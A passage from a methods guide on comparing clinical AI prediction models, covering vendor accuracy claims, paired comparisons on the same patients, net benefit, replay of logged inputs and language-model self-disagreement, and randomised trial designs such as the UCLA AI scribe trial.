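Epic's figure was higher than the pooled one for all five tools. Patel and colleagues suggest several reasons, including overfitting to the development data, different patients and drift over time. But for version 2 of the sepsis model, Dutta and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.89, above the 0.84 to 0.88 that Epic reported, perhaps because the hospitals had trained the model on their own records. A team therefore cannot correct vendors' scores by subtracting a fixed amount from each one.

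The same threshold can also give different sensitivity and PPV in different populations. At a threshold of 45, the end-of-life index had a sensitivity of 63% and a PPV of 38% in patients with metastatic cancer, but 23% and 22% in a general population aged 65 and over. Its AUROC was higher in the general population (0.82 against 0.73), so the index looked better in the cancer patients by PPV and worse by AUROC.

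When rival products are tested in different studies, their scores reflect differences between the studies as well as between the models. Dutta and colleagues compared their results for Epic's sepsis model with published results for SepsisFinder, a model from the Karolinska Institute in Sweden. SepsisFinder had the higher AUROC (0.95 against 0.89), but Epic's model had the higher AUPRC (0.24 against 0.19), even though sepsis was much less common among the patients it was tested on (2.9% against 9.7%). A model with an AUROC of 0.95 would normally have an AUPRC far more than twice the event rate, so SepsisFinder's AUPRC and its 9.7% sepsis rate were probably calculated over different units, such as hours and patients. Dutta and colleagues concluded that a direct comparison was difficult.

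### A checklist for reading a vendor's comparison

1. **Same patients.** Ask whether both models scored the same patients at the same moments. If they did not, treat the two scores as separate findings. The next section explains how to run a comparison that avoids most of the problems above.
2. **Event rate.** Find it for each study. Recalculate the PPV at your own rate, using the sensitivity and specificity for patients like yours.
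3. **Who is in the log.** Check whether it includes emergency visitors who went home, and what share of the events the vendor left out.
4. **Results by group.** Ask for the number of events and the sensitivity in each group, so that you can apply them to your own mix of patients. A vendor that offers only one overall AUROC has not given you enough to do this.
5. **Outcome rule.** Get the written query, including how it sets the time of onset. The name "Sepsis-3" is not enough.
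6. **Unit.** Find out whether the score is per patient, per alert or per prediction, over what time horizon, and whether it includes the muting rule that you plan to use.
7. **Dates.** Compare the months that each log covers, and ask what changed in coding, testing and treatment between them.
8. **Version and fitting.** Check whether the score comes from the model as shipped or from one that a hospital fitted to its own records, and which of the two you would get.
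9. **Visible or hidden.** Ask whether clinicians could see the alerts during the test, since their responses change the outcomes.
10. **Model-based c-statistic.** If the vendor explains a low score by saying that the patients were hard to tell apart, ask for this figure. If it is well above the observed AUROC, the explanation is wrong.

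## How can two models be compared on the same patients?

A paired comparison scores two models on the same patients, at the same moments, against the same outcomes. Event rate, case mix and season are then the same for both models, so neither can score better just because it ran in an easier setting. The ranking still applies only to patients like those in the comparison.

### The steps

1. Start with every patient whom either model was meant to score. If one model had no usable score before the event, count a miss for that model and keep the patient.
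2. Pick one clock. Models run on different schedules, so a team can take the times at which one model ran and give the other its most recent score at each of those times.
3. Apply one outcome label to both models, with one rule for the time of onset and one time horizon. If either model's alerts were live, the label also needs the checks for treated outcomes described earlier.
4. Match the alert thresholds. A team can set both models to the same sensitivity and compare their false alerts, or set both to the same number of alerts and compare the events they catch.
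5. Calculate the difference between the models and get its confidence interval by resampling whole patients. Draw patients at random, with replacement, until the new sample is as large as the original, and bring along every score that either model gave them. Score both models on this sample, subtract one result from the other, and repeat 1,000 times. The middle 95% of the differences is the interval.

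Step 5 resamples patients because one patient's scores are not independent evidence. One person can also have several stays. The 31,951 stays that Tuttle and colleagues studied came from 25,760 people. In *Multicenter Development and Prospective Validation of eCARTv5*, Churpek, Carey and colleagues (2025) tested eCARTv5, a model that predicts whether a ward patient will die or need intensive care in the next 24 hours. They reported an AUROC of 0.828 with an interval of 0.827 to 0.829 from 21.5 million live scores, but only 7,303 stays involved a deterioration. When they ran a bootstrap that accounted for repeated scores, eCARTv5 still outperformed the other models.

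### Why overlapping intervals are the wrong test

Teams often calculate a confidence interval for each model and call the result a tie if the intervals overlap. An invented example with 400 sepsis cases shows the problem.

| | Model B caught | Model B missed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A caught | 230 | 30 | 260 |
| Model A missed | 10 | 130 | 140 |
| Total | 240 | 160 | 400 |

Model A's sensitivity is 65%, with an interval of 60% to 70%. Model B's is 60%, with an interval of 55% to 65%. The intervals overlap, but they answer a different question, namely how much each figure would vary if the hospital had drawn other patients. An unusually hard set of patients would lower both models' figures together, and that shared bad luck cancels when one is subtracted from the other. The standard error of the difference therefore depends mainly on the patients whom only one model caught:

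*SE* = √(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)² / *n*) / *n*.

Here *b* is 30, *c* is 10 and *n* is 400, so *SE* is 1.6 percentage points. The difference is 5 points, with an interval of 1.9 to 8.1, so model A is better. If the two models had scored separate groups of 400 patients, the same sensitivities would give an interval of −1.7 to 11.7, which includes zero, so we could not tell which model is better.

Checking whether two confidence intervals overlap is a poor test of a difference, even between separate groups. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, a guide to common misinterpretations, gives the example of the intervals 1.04 to 4.96 and 4.16 to 19.84. They overlap, but a direct test of the difference gives a *P* value of 0.03.

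In the table, the 360 cases on which the models agree add nothing to the difference between them, so if clinicians can check only a few charts by hand, they should read the 40 on which the models disagree, without knowing which model raised the alert.

### Six warning scores at Yale New Haven

*Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* (Edelson, Churpek and colleagues, 2024) compared six scores on 362,926 stays at the seven hospital campuses of Yale New Haven Health, from March 2019 to November 2023. Three were commercial AI models, namely eCART (again the fifth version), Epic's deterioration index and the Rothman Index. The other three were point scores that a nurse can add up by hand, including NEWS, Britain's National Early Warning Score. The outcome was death on a ward or a direct transfer from a ward to intensive care within 24 hours of a score, which occurred in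 16,693 stays (4.6%).

Epic's index ran most often, so Edelson and colleagues compared the scores at its run times, carrying forward the latest value of each other score. They then drew one moment at random from each stay, and repeated this 100 times, so that long stays did not count more than short ones. The AUROC was 0.895 for eCART, 0.829 for NEWS, 0.828 for the Rothman Index and 0.808 for Epic's index. eCART had the highest AUROC at all seven campuses.

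The thresholds were based on the two cut-offs that NEWS already has. Each score's lower threshold was set to match the sensitivity of a NEWS of 5, and its upper threshold to match the specificity of a NEWS of 7. At the lower threshold, eCART's PPV was 17.3%, compared with 9.5% for NEWS and 6.3% for Epic's index.

A score with few possible values can't always be matched closely on sensitivity. For the Modified Early Warning Score, one of the point scores, the closest available sensitivity was 43.7%, while the other five were all between 50% and 52%. Its PPV of 8.2% is higher than that of Epic's index, but Edelson and colleagues warn that this may be misleading, since a stricter threshold usually raises the PPV.

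Thresholds that flag the same share of moments can flag different shares of stays. At the upper thresholds, each of the six scores was positive at about 2% of the moments, but the Rothman Index flagged 8.0% of stays at some point, while the Modified Early Warning Score flagged 16.7%. A hospital concerned about how many patients its nurses must go and see should match thresholds on stays.

Lead times need to be compared with the same caution. At the upper threshold, the median lead time was 11 hours for eCART, eight for NEWS, one for Epic's index and zero for the Rothman Index. Edelson and colleagues counted each missed event as a lead time of zero. The Rothman Index missed more than half of the events, catching 47.5%, so its median had to be zero. Epic's index caught 53.7%, so its median of one hour mostly reflects the events it missed, not how early its alerts typically came.

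### Net benefit from the alert counts

At the lower threshold, eCART caught 66 fewer deteriorations than NEWS and alerted on 41,540 fewer patients. Net benefit, introduced with the silent run, puts these two differences on one scale. For clinicians who would act on any risk of at least 10% (a *p* of 10%), each false alert counts one ninth as much as a true one.

At the lower threshold, eCART alerted on 73,761 stays, of which 13,989 included a deterioration and 59,772 did not. Its net benefit is

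(13,989 − 59,772 / 9) / 362,926 = 0.020, or 2.0%.

NEWS alerted on 115,301 stays and caught 14,055 deteriorations, so it had 101,246 false alerts and a net benefit of 0.8%. The table also shows Epic's index and the upper thresholds.

| Score and threshold | Stays with an alert | Deteriorations caught | Net benefit at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| eCART, 94 | 73,761 | 13,989 | 2.0% |
| NEWS, 5 | 115,301 | 14,055 | 0.8% |
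| Epic's index, 41 | 121,471 | 13,685 | 0.5% |
| eCART, 97 | 46,682 | 12,711 | 2.5% |
| NEWS, 7 | 51,491 | 11,238 | 1.9% |
| Epic's index, 54 | 37,996 | 8,967 | 1.6% |

At the lower threshold, eCART's lead of about 1.25 points over NEWS is equivalent, per 1,000 stays, to finding 12 or 13 more deteriorating patients with no extra false alerts, or to raising about 110 fewer false alerts while catching the same number of patients. NEWS would be the better choice only for clinicians willing to accept more than 600 false alerts to catch one more deterioration.

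The lower half of the table matters just as much to a hospital that already uses NEWS. For clinicians with a *p* of 10%, raising the NEWS threshold from 5 to 7 gains 1.1 points, almost as much as replacing NEWS with eCART at its lower threshold. With both scores at their upper thresholds, eCART's advantage is 0.6 points, or about six patients per 1,000 stays. A vendor could honestly report the larger gap, but a hospital that had already raised its NEWS threshold would gain the smaller one by switching.

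These figures have two limitations. The Yale thresholds came from matching to NEWS, so they are probably not each score's best threshold for a *p* of 10%. The method in *Extensions to decision curve analysis* instead converts a score into a predicted risk and flags every patient whose risk is above *p*. The counts are also generous, because an alert at any time before the event counts as a catch, so an alert four days before a patient went to intensive care counts the same as one four hours before.

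Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, argue that confidence intervals matter little in choosing between models. In their example, someone rushing home should take a bus route that has averaged 30 minutes over one that has averaged 35, even if the difference is not statistically significant. The argument works when both options take the same effort, but replacing a hospital's warning score takes months of work, and a difference that might be due to chance may not justify it. Vickers and colleagues do allow for the burden of using a model on each patient. A team decides the most patients it would be willing to put through the new model to find one case if the model were perfect, and subtracts the reciprocal of that number from the model's net benefit. If a candidate needed an extra nursing assessment, and the team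 would accept at most 200 assessments per case found, the deduction would be 1/200, or 0.5 points. That would nearly cancel eCART's advantage at the upper threshold.

Net benefit can also rank two models differently from the AUROC. Vickers and colleagues give the example of a model whose predictions have all been divided by 10. The AUROC stays the same, but a patient with a 40% risk of cancer is told the risk is 4% and turns down the biopsy.

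### Live scores and recomputed scores

Edelson and colleagues disclose that Edelson holds equity in AgileMD, the company behind eCART, and that both Edelson and Churpek earn royalties from their patents on it. This conflict of interest matters less because the Yale patients were new to eCARTv5, which Churpek and colleagues had built on patients from Illinois, and because anyone can use the published alert counts to recalculate the net benefit as above. Even so, a hospital about to spend money on eCART should want people with no stake in it to repeat the comparison.

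The more technical problem is that the scores came from two sources. The hospitals logged Epic's index and the Rothman Index as they ran live. Edelson and colleagues calculated eCART, NEWS and the other point scores afterwards from stored data, which can include corrected values and vital signs that a nurse entered late and backdated.

Churpek and colleagues measured how much recomputing scores changes the results for one model, eCART. On 162,335 stays, the live system produced 17.1 million eCART scores with an AUROC of 0.817, and the later calculation produced 15.3 million with an AUROC of 0.825. That gain of 0.008 is too small to explain eCART's lead of 0.087 over Epic's index. eCART's lead over NEWS is even more certain, because both scores were recomputed. It is less certain that NEWS, which is simple enough to calculate by hand, beat two commercial AI models, though that finding drew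 more attention. NEWS led Epic's index by 0.021 and the Rothman Index by 0.001. If recomputing helped NEWS as much as it helped eCART, which nobody has checked, it would account for more than a third of the lead over Epic's index and all of the lead over the Rothman Index.

Clinicians' responses to the two live scores may also have changed the outcomes. At four of the campuses, rapid response nurses received alerts on their phones. eCART's lead over Epic's index was 0.067 to 0.098 at those four and 0.075 to 0.139 at the other three. Edelson and colleagues find this consistency reassuring, but it is only partly so because clinicians without phone alerts may still have seen the score in the chart.

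Earlier studies at the University of Michigan and Vanderbilt University found that Epic's index appeared to outperform NEWS. Edelson and colleagues point out that the Vanderbilt study counted calls to the rapid response team as deterioration, and that clinicians who could see the index may have made some of those calls because of it. Even when two models are compared on the same patients, the outcome label can favour one of them.

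The difference between two models on the same patients can still vary less across studies than either model's own AUROC. In Churpek and colleagues' retrospective test, which counted every score, eCART had an AUROC of 0.834 and NEWS had 0.766. Both were about 0.06 higher at Yale, where each stay contributed one moment at a time, but the gap between them was almost the same (0.066 at Yale and 0.068 in Churpek's test). The two studies share researchers and may share some patients, since both include hospitals in Connecticut, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent studies.

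### Two versions of Epic's sepsis model

Wong and colleagues compared two versions of Epic's sepsis model in live use on the same patients, across 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems. The health systems had switched their alerts to version 2, while version 1 kept scoring patients silently. The researchers judged both versions against the Sepsis-3 definition and, at each site, set each version's threshold to catch 60% of cases.

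| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC, range across sites | 0.65–0.84 | 0.82–0.92 |
| PPV at 60% sensitivity | 7–14% | 13–26% |
| False alerts per true alert | 6–13 | 3–7 |

Version 2 kept its lead at every site at every threshold, and also when Wong and colleagues counted only scores from before clinicians first ordered antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture. But the comparison was uneven in three ways.

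**Only version 2 triggered alerts.** An alert can itself lead to a patient being labeled as having sepsis, as described earlier, and patients whom only version 1 flagged got no alert. Wong and colleagues concede that this could have inflated version 2's accuracy. They argue that the effect was probably small, because neither the sepsis rate nor the rest of the workflow changed after the switch.

The steady rate is only weak evidence, because version 1 was already triggering alerts before the switch and may have been creating sepsis labels too. If version 2 then created a similar number among different patients, the total would stay the same, but the labels would shift towards the patients version 2 flags and make it look better. Treatment that prevents sepsis would make version 2 look worse.

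Wong and colleagues say that running both versions silently would have been ideal, but the hospitals relied on the alerts for care. A hospital planning a replacement can get closer to this ideal by running the candidate silently for a few months before the switch and the old model silently for a few months after. The old model has the advantage of being live in the first period and the candidate has it in the second, so a candidate that does better in both periods does not owe its lead to being live.

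**Only version 2 was tuned locally.** Version 1 is a regression with fixed coefficients, according to Dutta and colleagues, whereas each site had fitted version 2 to its own past patients. The comparison is fair for a hospital choosing between the two products, since it would get the tuned version 2. But the result can't show how much of the improvement came from the new algorithm and how much from the fitting, and Wong and colleagues say they cannot comment on version 2 without local tuning. A hospital that can refit its current model should add the refitted model to the comparison as a third model, because it might close much of the gap for less work.

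**The exclusions followed version 2's rules.** The first-hour exclusions that Epic advises for version 2 (see the previous section) removed 9.8% to 30.1% of sepsis cases. The advice does not apply to version 1, but Wong and colleagues dropped the same patients from its results for consistency. If version 1 had flagged any of these patients in time, those correct alerts did not count towards its results.

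The effect could be large at Michigan, which lost the most cases. Counting the dropped patients as misses lowers version 2's sensitivity there to about 42%. If version 1 had given a usable warning for half of them (an invented figure), its sensitivity would be about 57%. These numbers would overstate the clinical loss, because patients who meet the criteria within an hour of arriving have often already caught a doctor's attention. But the published figures do not show which version would be better for all of Michigan's sepsis patients, which step 1 of the method would have shown.

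### Replaying logged inputs through a candidate

A team that has stored its model's inputs can often compare a candidate with the current model without a new silent run. The team runs the candidate on the logged inputs, then compares its scores with the current model's logged scores and the known outcomes. This can cover a year of records in days.

The method works best when both models use the same inputs. If the candidate needs others, the team has to fetch them from the data warehouse, which may include values that had not arrived in time for a live prediction. For instance, eCART uses 97 inputs, including the highest respiratory rate of the past 24 hours, which none of the other Yale scores uses. The gap of 0.008 between its live and recomputed scores gives a rough idea of how much late values can help. A candidate that outperforms the current model in a replay by less than that is not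 clearly better.

The current model may also have affected the inputs, as in Bern, where lactate tests became more frequent after an alarm. A candidate replayed on those records would receive recent lactate results that the current model's alarms had prompted. Its sensitivity could be lower once it replaced the current model and no longer had those results. A team can check by replaying only the moments before the current model's first alarm in each stay, although this leaves out patients who deteriorated after that alarm.

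Language models add further difficulties, which are more serious for some tools than others. Extracting facts from charts is the easy case, because the notes are the same whichever model is used. The team has to store the exact instructions and any retrieved documents, which Noori and colleagues include in MedLog's input and artifact fields.

A tool that drafts notes from a recording of the visit is harder to judge. The recording does not depend on the model, so the candidate can write its own draft from the same recording. But teams often score a draft by how much the doctor changed before signing, and the doctor edited the current model's draft. The signed note will share that draft's wording and order, so the candidate will seem to need more editing even if its draft is just as good. The team needs reviewers who compare both drafts with the recording without knowing which model wrote which.

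Replay largely fails for conversational tools. Suppose a patient tells a hospital's chatbot about chest tightness, and the current model asks how long it has lasted, but the candidate would have asked whether the patient was short of breath. The log contains no answer to the candidate's question. If the team gives the candidate the logged conversation, it is testing how well the candidate continues a conversation that another model led. Replay can fairly compare only the models' first replies. To compare later replies, the team needs new conversations with real patients, or with people or software playing them, though simulated patients may not behave like real ones.

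### How much does a model disagree with itself?

A replayed language model can give a different answer each time, so the team needs to know how much of the disagreement between two models comes from this variation. In Noori and colleagues' San Diego pilot, the model's repeated answers agreed 95.4% of the time on average, and all of the answers agreed for 83.6% of patient-question pairs. The rate differed widely by question.

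| Question | Agreement between repeated runs |
|---|---|
| Is the patient pregnant? | 100% |
| Did the patient refuse treatment? | 98.9% |
| Where did the patient go on discharge? | 98.9% |
| Does the note show that the patient had already left? | 90.0% |
| Did the patient have severe sepsis? | 88.4% |
| Was there an infection? | 86.4% |

Suppose a candidate gives a different answer from the current model on 14% of the infection questions. The current model's own answers change between repeat runs on 13.6% of them, so the 14% is barely more than its normal variation. The same rate on the pregnancy question would be a real difference, because the current model never changed its answer there.

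The comparison has a simple form. Let *D*(*A*, *B*) be how often one run of model A disagrees with one run of model B, and *D*(*A*, *A*) how often two runs of model A disagree. Then

excess disagreement = *D*(*A*, *B*) − (*D*(*A*, *A*) + *D*(*B*, *B*)) / 2.

For yes-or-no questions, the excess equals the average of (*a* − *b*)², where *a* and *b* are the two models' chances of answering yes to the same question about the same chart. It is zero only if the models have the same chance of answering yes on every chart. If the current model disagrees with itself 4.6% of the time and the candidate 3.4%, the baseline is their average, 4%. A 9% disagreement rate between the models is then an excess of five points, while a 4% rate is no evidence of any difference. The team has to run each model more than once on the same charts to measure how often it disagrees with itself.

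In San Diego, the report uses the majority answer from seven runs, so a team should compare the models' majority answers. Voting removes much, but not all, of the variation. If a model answers yes in five of seven runs on average, a new set of seven runs will produce a majority of no about one time in nine.

Even a large excess shows only that the models differ. To find out which is right more often, someone has to read the charts on which their majority answers conflict. As with the 40 sepsis patients above, only these charts affect the difference in accuracy.

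### Comparing models before the outcomes arrive

All of these methods need outcomes, so a hospital comparing models that predict five-year survival would have to wait five years. *Comparing survival prediction models with sharp bounds on Brier-risk differences* (Choi, Kim and Kim, 2026) describes a way to get a provisional answer sooner. It requires both models' predictions for the hospital's own patients, plus predictions and outcomes for patients elsewhere.

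The measure is the Brier risk, the average squared gap between the predicted chance of survival and what happened (1 for survival, 0 for death). Lower is better. Suppose the current model gives a group of patients an 80% chance of survival and the candidate gives them 70%. If a share *m* of them survive, the candidate's Brier risk minus the current model's is

0.70² − 0.80² − 2 × (0.70 − 0.80) × *m* = −0.15 + 0.2 × *m*.

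A negative difference favours the candidate. Here the difference is negative if fewer than 75% of the patients survive, because 75% is the midpoint between the two predictions. The hospital does not know *m* yet, but 72% of the patients with this pair of predictions survived at the other hospital. If *m* were the same here, the difference would be −0.006.

Survival at the two hospitals may differ, so Choi and colleagues let the odds of survival vary by up to a factor set by a parameter, γ. With γ at 0.1, the odds can be about 10% higher or lower, which puts *m* between 69.9% and 74.0%. The difference is between −0.010 and −0.002, so the candidate is better across the whole range. With γ at 0.2, the odds can vary by about 20% either way, and *m* can be as high as 75.9%. The difference is between −0.014 and +0.002, so either model could be better.

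The important step is to bound the difference between the two models' Brier risks directly. If the team instead calculated a range for each model's risk with γ at 0.1 and subtracted the ranges, it would get −0.026 to +0.014, which doesn't show which model has the lower risk. That calculation compares the candidate's risk if 74.0% of the patients survive with the current model's risk if 69.9% of the same patients survive, and both cannot be true. Judging a difference by whether two confidence intervals overlap is the same mistake.

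A real comparison averages over all the patients and puts a 95% margin for sampling error around the average. The method supports the candidate if the whole range is below zero and the current model if the whole range is above zero. Otherwise it advises deferring the decision because the evidence is too weak to show which model is better, which does not mean the models are equally good.

The method usually defers. Choi and colleagues tried it on two breast cancer datasets and one childhood kidney cancer dataset, splitting each 100 ways into data for building the models and data for judging them. With γ at 0.2, it supported the candidate in 30, 11 and 8 of the 100 splits, and with γ at 0.5 in only one of the 300 splits. It never contradicted the estimate from the outcomes that came in later. But the candidate was ahead in all of those estimates, so these datasets could not be used to test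 whether the method would wrongly favour a worse candidate. In simulations where the current model was better, the method favoured the worse model at most once in 1,000 runs.

The method's main weakness is that γ can't be determined from the hospital's own predictions. A team has to argue for a value from clinical knowledge, and should report the value at which the verdict changes to a deferral. The 95% ranges were also too narrow when follow-up was poor. In simulations that lost 70% of patients before their outcome was known, the ranges contained the true bounds only 81% to 86% of the time.

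A lower Brier risk may also make no difference to care, which is the objection in *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests*. In the example, the two models predict a 20% and a 30% risk of death for the patients. A clinic that treats everyone with a risk above 10% would treat these patients whichever model it used.

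## When does choosing between models need a randomised trial?

A paired comparison can show which of two models predicts better on a hospital's own patients, but not which one leads to better care. The clinicians saw only one model's output, or neither's, so the log doesn't record how they would have responded to an output they didn't see, or whether their response would have helped. For example, NYU Langone Health in New York ran a randomised trial of a COVID-19 model and found that showing clinicians the patients' risk scores was safe but did not shorten hospital stays, according to its *Rapid Randomized Controlled Trial Lab*.

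If a prediction leads to a fixed action with a known benefit, a team can usually work out which model is better from paired records. If the benefit depends on how people use the tool, the team needs to randomly assign clinicians or patients to one model or the other.

### Two documentation tools at UCLA

An ambient AI scribe records a patient's visit and drafts the doctor's note. UCLA Health tested two, Microsoft's DAX Copilot and Nabla, before deciding between them. In *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, Lukac, Turner and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 238 outpatient physicians in 14 specialties to DAX, Nabla or their usual way of writing notes. The trial (NCT06792890) ran from 4 November 2024 to 3 January 2025 and covered about 72,000 visits. Its main outcome was the change in time physicians spent writing each note.

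Compared with usual care, time in notes fell by 9.5% with Nabla (95% confidence interval 1.8% to 17.2%) and by 1.7% with DAX (9.4% decrease to 5.9% increase). Nabla was the only tool with a statistically significant improvement, as Nabla's *NEJM AI trial reports efficiency gains for physicians* points out, but this does not show that Nabla is better than DAX. If DAX had saved 6%, with an interval of the same width, its result would still not have been significant, yet the gap between the tools would have been only 3.5 percentage points, with an interval of roughly −4 to +11.

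Choosing between the tools requires a direct comparison of the two groups. The trial's preprint, *A Randomized-Clinical Trial of Two Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes*, reports that Nabla users spent 7.8% less time in notes than DAX users (interval 0.1% to 15.5%, *P* = 0.05). This narrowly favours Nabla, but the difference would not be statistically significant after correcting for three comparisons among three groups.

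According to UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time*, the average note took Nabla users 41 seconds less than before, but it also took the control group 18 seconds less. A before-and-after study without a control group would have attributed all 41 seconds to Nabla.

A comparison of logged drafts would probably not have found the difference. Physicians rated the two tools almost the same for how often they made clinically significant errors (2.7 for DAX and 2.8 for Nabla on a five-point scale). Comparing visits with and without a scribe would not have worked either, because physicians chose which visits to use the tools in, and used DAX in only 33.5% of their visits and Nabla in 29.5%.

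The choice also depends on which outcome matters most. Burnout, task load and exhaustion scores all improved slightly more with DAX than with Nabla, so these results give a hospital that cares mainly about burnout no reason to pay extra for Nabla. A later analysis, registered in ISRCTN as *Impact of Ambient AI scribe tools on patient experience*, combines the two scribe groups. It can therefore show whether scribes affect patients' experience, but not which scribe is better.

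### Patient, clinician, ward or period

UCLA randomised physicians. A team could also randomise patients, wards or periods of time, and the choice can determine whether the trial works, as NYU Langone found in its first rapid trial. That trial compared two versions of an alert reminding nurses to order flu vaccinations. The health record could randomise patients but not staff, so the trial randomised patients (Horwitz, Kuznetsova and Jones, 2019, *Creating a Learning Health System through Rapid-Cycle, Randomized Testing*). Nearly every nurse then saw both versions while caring for different patients. The trial covered 91,168 alerts and found no difference between the versions.

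This is *contamination*, where people in one group are exposed to what the other group gets. It usually makes two options look more alike than they are. For their next alert, which prompted doctors to help patients stop smoking, Horwitz and colleagues randomised whole practices. After four weeks and 15,353 visits, the version that mentioned that doctors could bill for the counselling had performed best.

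Randomising groups such as practices requires more patients than randomising individuals, because patients in the same group tend to have similar outcomes. The usual multiplier is 1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*, where *m* is the number of patients per group and *ρ* is the correlation between their outcomes. With 50 patients per practice and a correlation of only 0.02, the trial needs about twice as many patients.

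If two risk models trigger identical alerts, randomising patients is often good enough because clinicians can't tell which model produced an alert. Some contamination remains, because a run of false alarms from one model may lead a nurse to ignore the other's alerts too. If the tools look different or need different training, the team should randomise clinicians or wards instead.

Randomising periods is convenient when staff find it hard to keep switching. NYU Langone's callers found it confusing to change phone scripts between calls, so they changed every week. Short periods reduce seasonal effects, but habits can carry over from one period to the next.

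### Designs that change over time

In a *stepped-wedge* trial, everyone starts with usual care and switches to the new tool at a randomly chosen time. *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence* (Afshar and Baumann, 2026) describes how UW Health in Wisconsin used this design to test an AI scribe made by Abridge. The trial randomised 66 clinicians to three waves, six weeks apart.

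| Wave | Weeks 1–6 | Weeks 7–12 | Weeks 13–18 | Weeks 19–24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (22 clinicians) | Usual | Scribe | Scribe | Scribe |
| 2 (21 clinicians) | Usual | Usual | Scribe | Scribe |
| 3 (23 clinicians) | Usual | Usual | Usual | Scribe |

In weeks 7 to 12 only the first wave has the scribe, so comparing it with the other two separates the scribe's effect from the season's. In the last six weeks all three waves have it, so estimates from those weeks depend more on the statistical model.

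Burnout fell, but the gain in professional fulfilment was not significant. Documentation time fell by 0.36 hours (about 22 minutes) a day, according to a summary at Consultant360. UW Health's *New research shows ambient AI measurably improves health care practitioner well-being* reports a larger saving of 30 minutes. When Afshar and Baumann removed the most extreme 0.5% of values, the saving was still 0.34 hours, but the saving in after-hours work was no longer significant once they removed the top 3%. A team should therefore write down how it will handle extreme values before it sees the results.

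A stepped wedge suits a hospital that already expects to adopt a tool and can't train everyone at once. UW Health has since extended its scribe to about 800 clinicians. The design is less suitable when a hospital hasn't decided between two products, because everyone has the new one by the end of the trial and the hospital has to withdraw it if the result is bad.

A *crossover* trial, in which each unit uses both options in turn, suits that choice better. The Bern trial of BEACON, the intensive care model described earlier, uses this design to compare the alerts with no alerts (NCT07119411). ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *ICU Background Early Awareness for Critical deterioratiON (BEACON)* describes two intensive care units, each made up of two sub-units. In each unit, one randomly chosen sub-unit gets the alerts first, and later the two swap. With only four sub-units, a difference between them could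 easily look like an effect of the model if they did not swap.

At each swap, the trial enrols no new patients for two weeks and stops counting those still in the unit, so that each patient stays in one group. Some carry-over may remain because doctors can still look for things they learned from the alerts.

The trial plans to enrol 1,962 patients and measures a *win ratio*. Each patient with alerts is paired with every control patient of similar severity. If only one of the two is alive after 28 days, that patient wins. Otherwise the comparison moves on to the number of new organ failures, and then to how badly the circulation and lungs were affected. The ratio is the alert group's wins divided by its losses, so a figure above 1 favours the alerts. There are no results yet, and the registry copy at Syfrah (2025) gives May 2027 as the expected date for the main outcome.

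Tools can also change during a trial. Afshar and Baumann note that the vendor controls the scribe and may update it without notice, so they checked usage and documentation measures every two weeks for sudden shifts. The hospital in Bern began to suppress alarms from the first hour after admission, as the first section described. A trial that runs across such a change measures a mixture of two versions, so the deployment records need to show which version each patient had.

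### Randomising only the disagreements

Two models that mostly agree lead to the same care for most patients, and those patients add nothing to a comparison except noise. Hot, Bossuyt and colleagues (2021), in *Randomized test-treatment studies with an outlook on adaptive designs*, give the relation for any two tests:

effect among patients on whom the tests disagree = effect among all patients / share of patients on whom they disagree.

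In an invented example, models A and B disagree on 10% of patients. Of those patients, 20% deteriorate if clinicians see model A's output and 15% if they see model B's. Of the other patients, 17.5% deteriorate either way. The effect is 5 percentage points among the disagreements but only 0.5 points overall. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5% level, each group needs

*n* = 7.85 × (*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)) / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

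patients, where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the event rates in the two groups.

| Design | Patients screened | Patients randomised |
|---|---|---|
| Randomise everyone | 181,000 | 181,000 |
| Run both models, randomise only disagreements | 18,000 | 1,800 |

If two models disagree on one patient in ten, a trial that randomises everyone needs 100 times as many randomised patients as one that randomises only the patients they disagree on. Including everyone dilutes the effect tenfold, and the required number grows with the square of the dilution. The larger trial also has to screen ten times as many patients. A team can estimate the disagreement rate from its paired logs before it plans the trial.

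The design has drawbacks when the tests are scans or laboratory tests. Every patient has to undergo both tests. *Diagnostic randomized controlled trials* warns that staff will know the results conflict, which could affect how they treat the patient and make consent harder to obtain. Patients with conflicting results may also differ from other patients, so the findings may not apply to everyone.

The first two problems are much smaller for AI models. Running a second model on the same data requires nothing more from the patient, and the software can hide one output without revealing that the models disagreed. In the design Hot and colleagues call *random disclosure*, both models score every patient, clinicians see the output of one, chosen at random, and the team can analyse either all patients or only those on whom the models disagree. In the example, this design would randomise about 18,000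 patients on arrival, of whom 1,800 would turn out to be informative.

Hooper, Díaz-Ordaz and colleagues (2013), in *Comparing diagnostic tests*, also recommend randomising before the tests, partly because doctors and patients who know the results may no longer be willing to leave the choice to chance. They show that this loses no precision if the analysis uses the agreement between the tests. In one published example, giving everyone both tests made recruitment nearly four times more efficient than in a conventional trial.

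The team should analyse patients flagged only by the new model separately from those flagged only by the old one, because a hospital might do well to follow the new model when it adds an alert but not when it removes one. If the models score patients throughout the day, an alert changes the patient's care and therefore both models' later scores. The team should therefore classify patients at the first moment when only one model would alert. Two models that flag the same patient three hours apart then count as disagreeing, so the team may find a much higher disagreement rate than if it compared alerts over whole stays.

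### Reusing an earlier trial

A hospital that has already run a trial of its current model may not need an entirely new trial to test the next one. *Data reuse enables cost-efficient randomized trials of medical AI models* (Nercessian, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proposes reusing data from earlier patients whom both models flag and recruiting mainly patients whom only the new model flags. When the two trials are the same size and the models flag equal numbers of patients, the number of new recruits is the original sample size times one minus the overlap between the patients they flag.

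One simulated trial offers an extra MRI scan to women whom Mirai, a model that reads mammograms, places at high risk of breast cancer. Run from scratch, the trial would need 20,392 women. An earlier model had flagged 46.6% of Mirai's riskiest 5%, so the trial could reuse 9,503 records and recruit only 10,889 women, saving about $2.85 million in scans. But the overlap between Mirai and an older model trained to judge breast density was only 2.5%, which would leave almost nothing to reuse. For pairs of sepsis models, the overlap was 52% and 65%.

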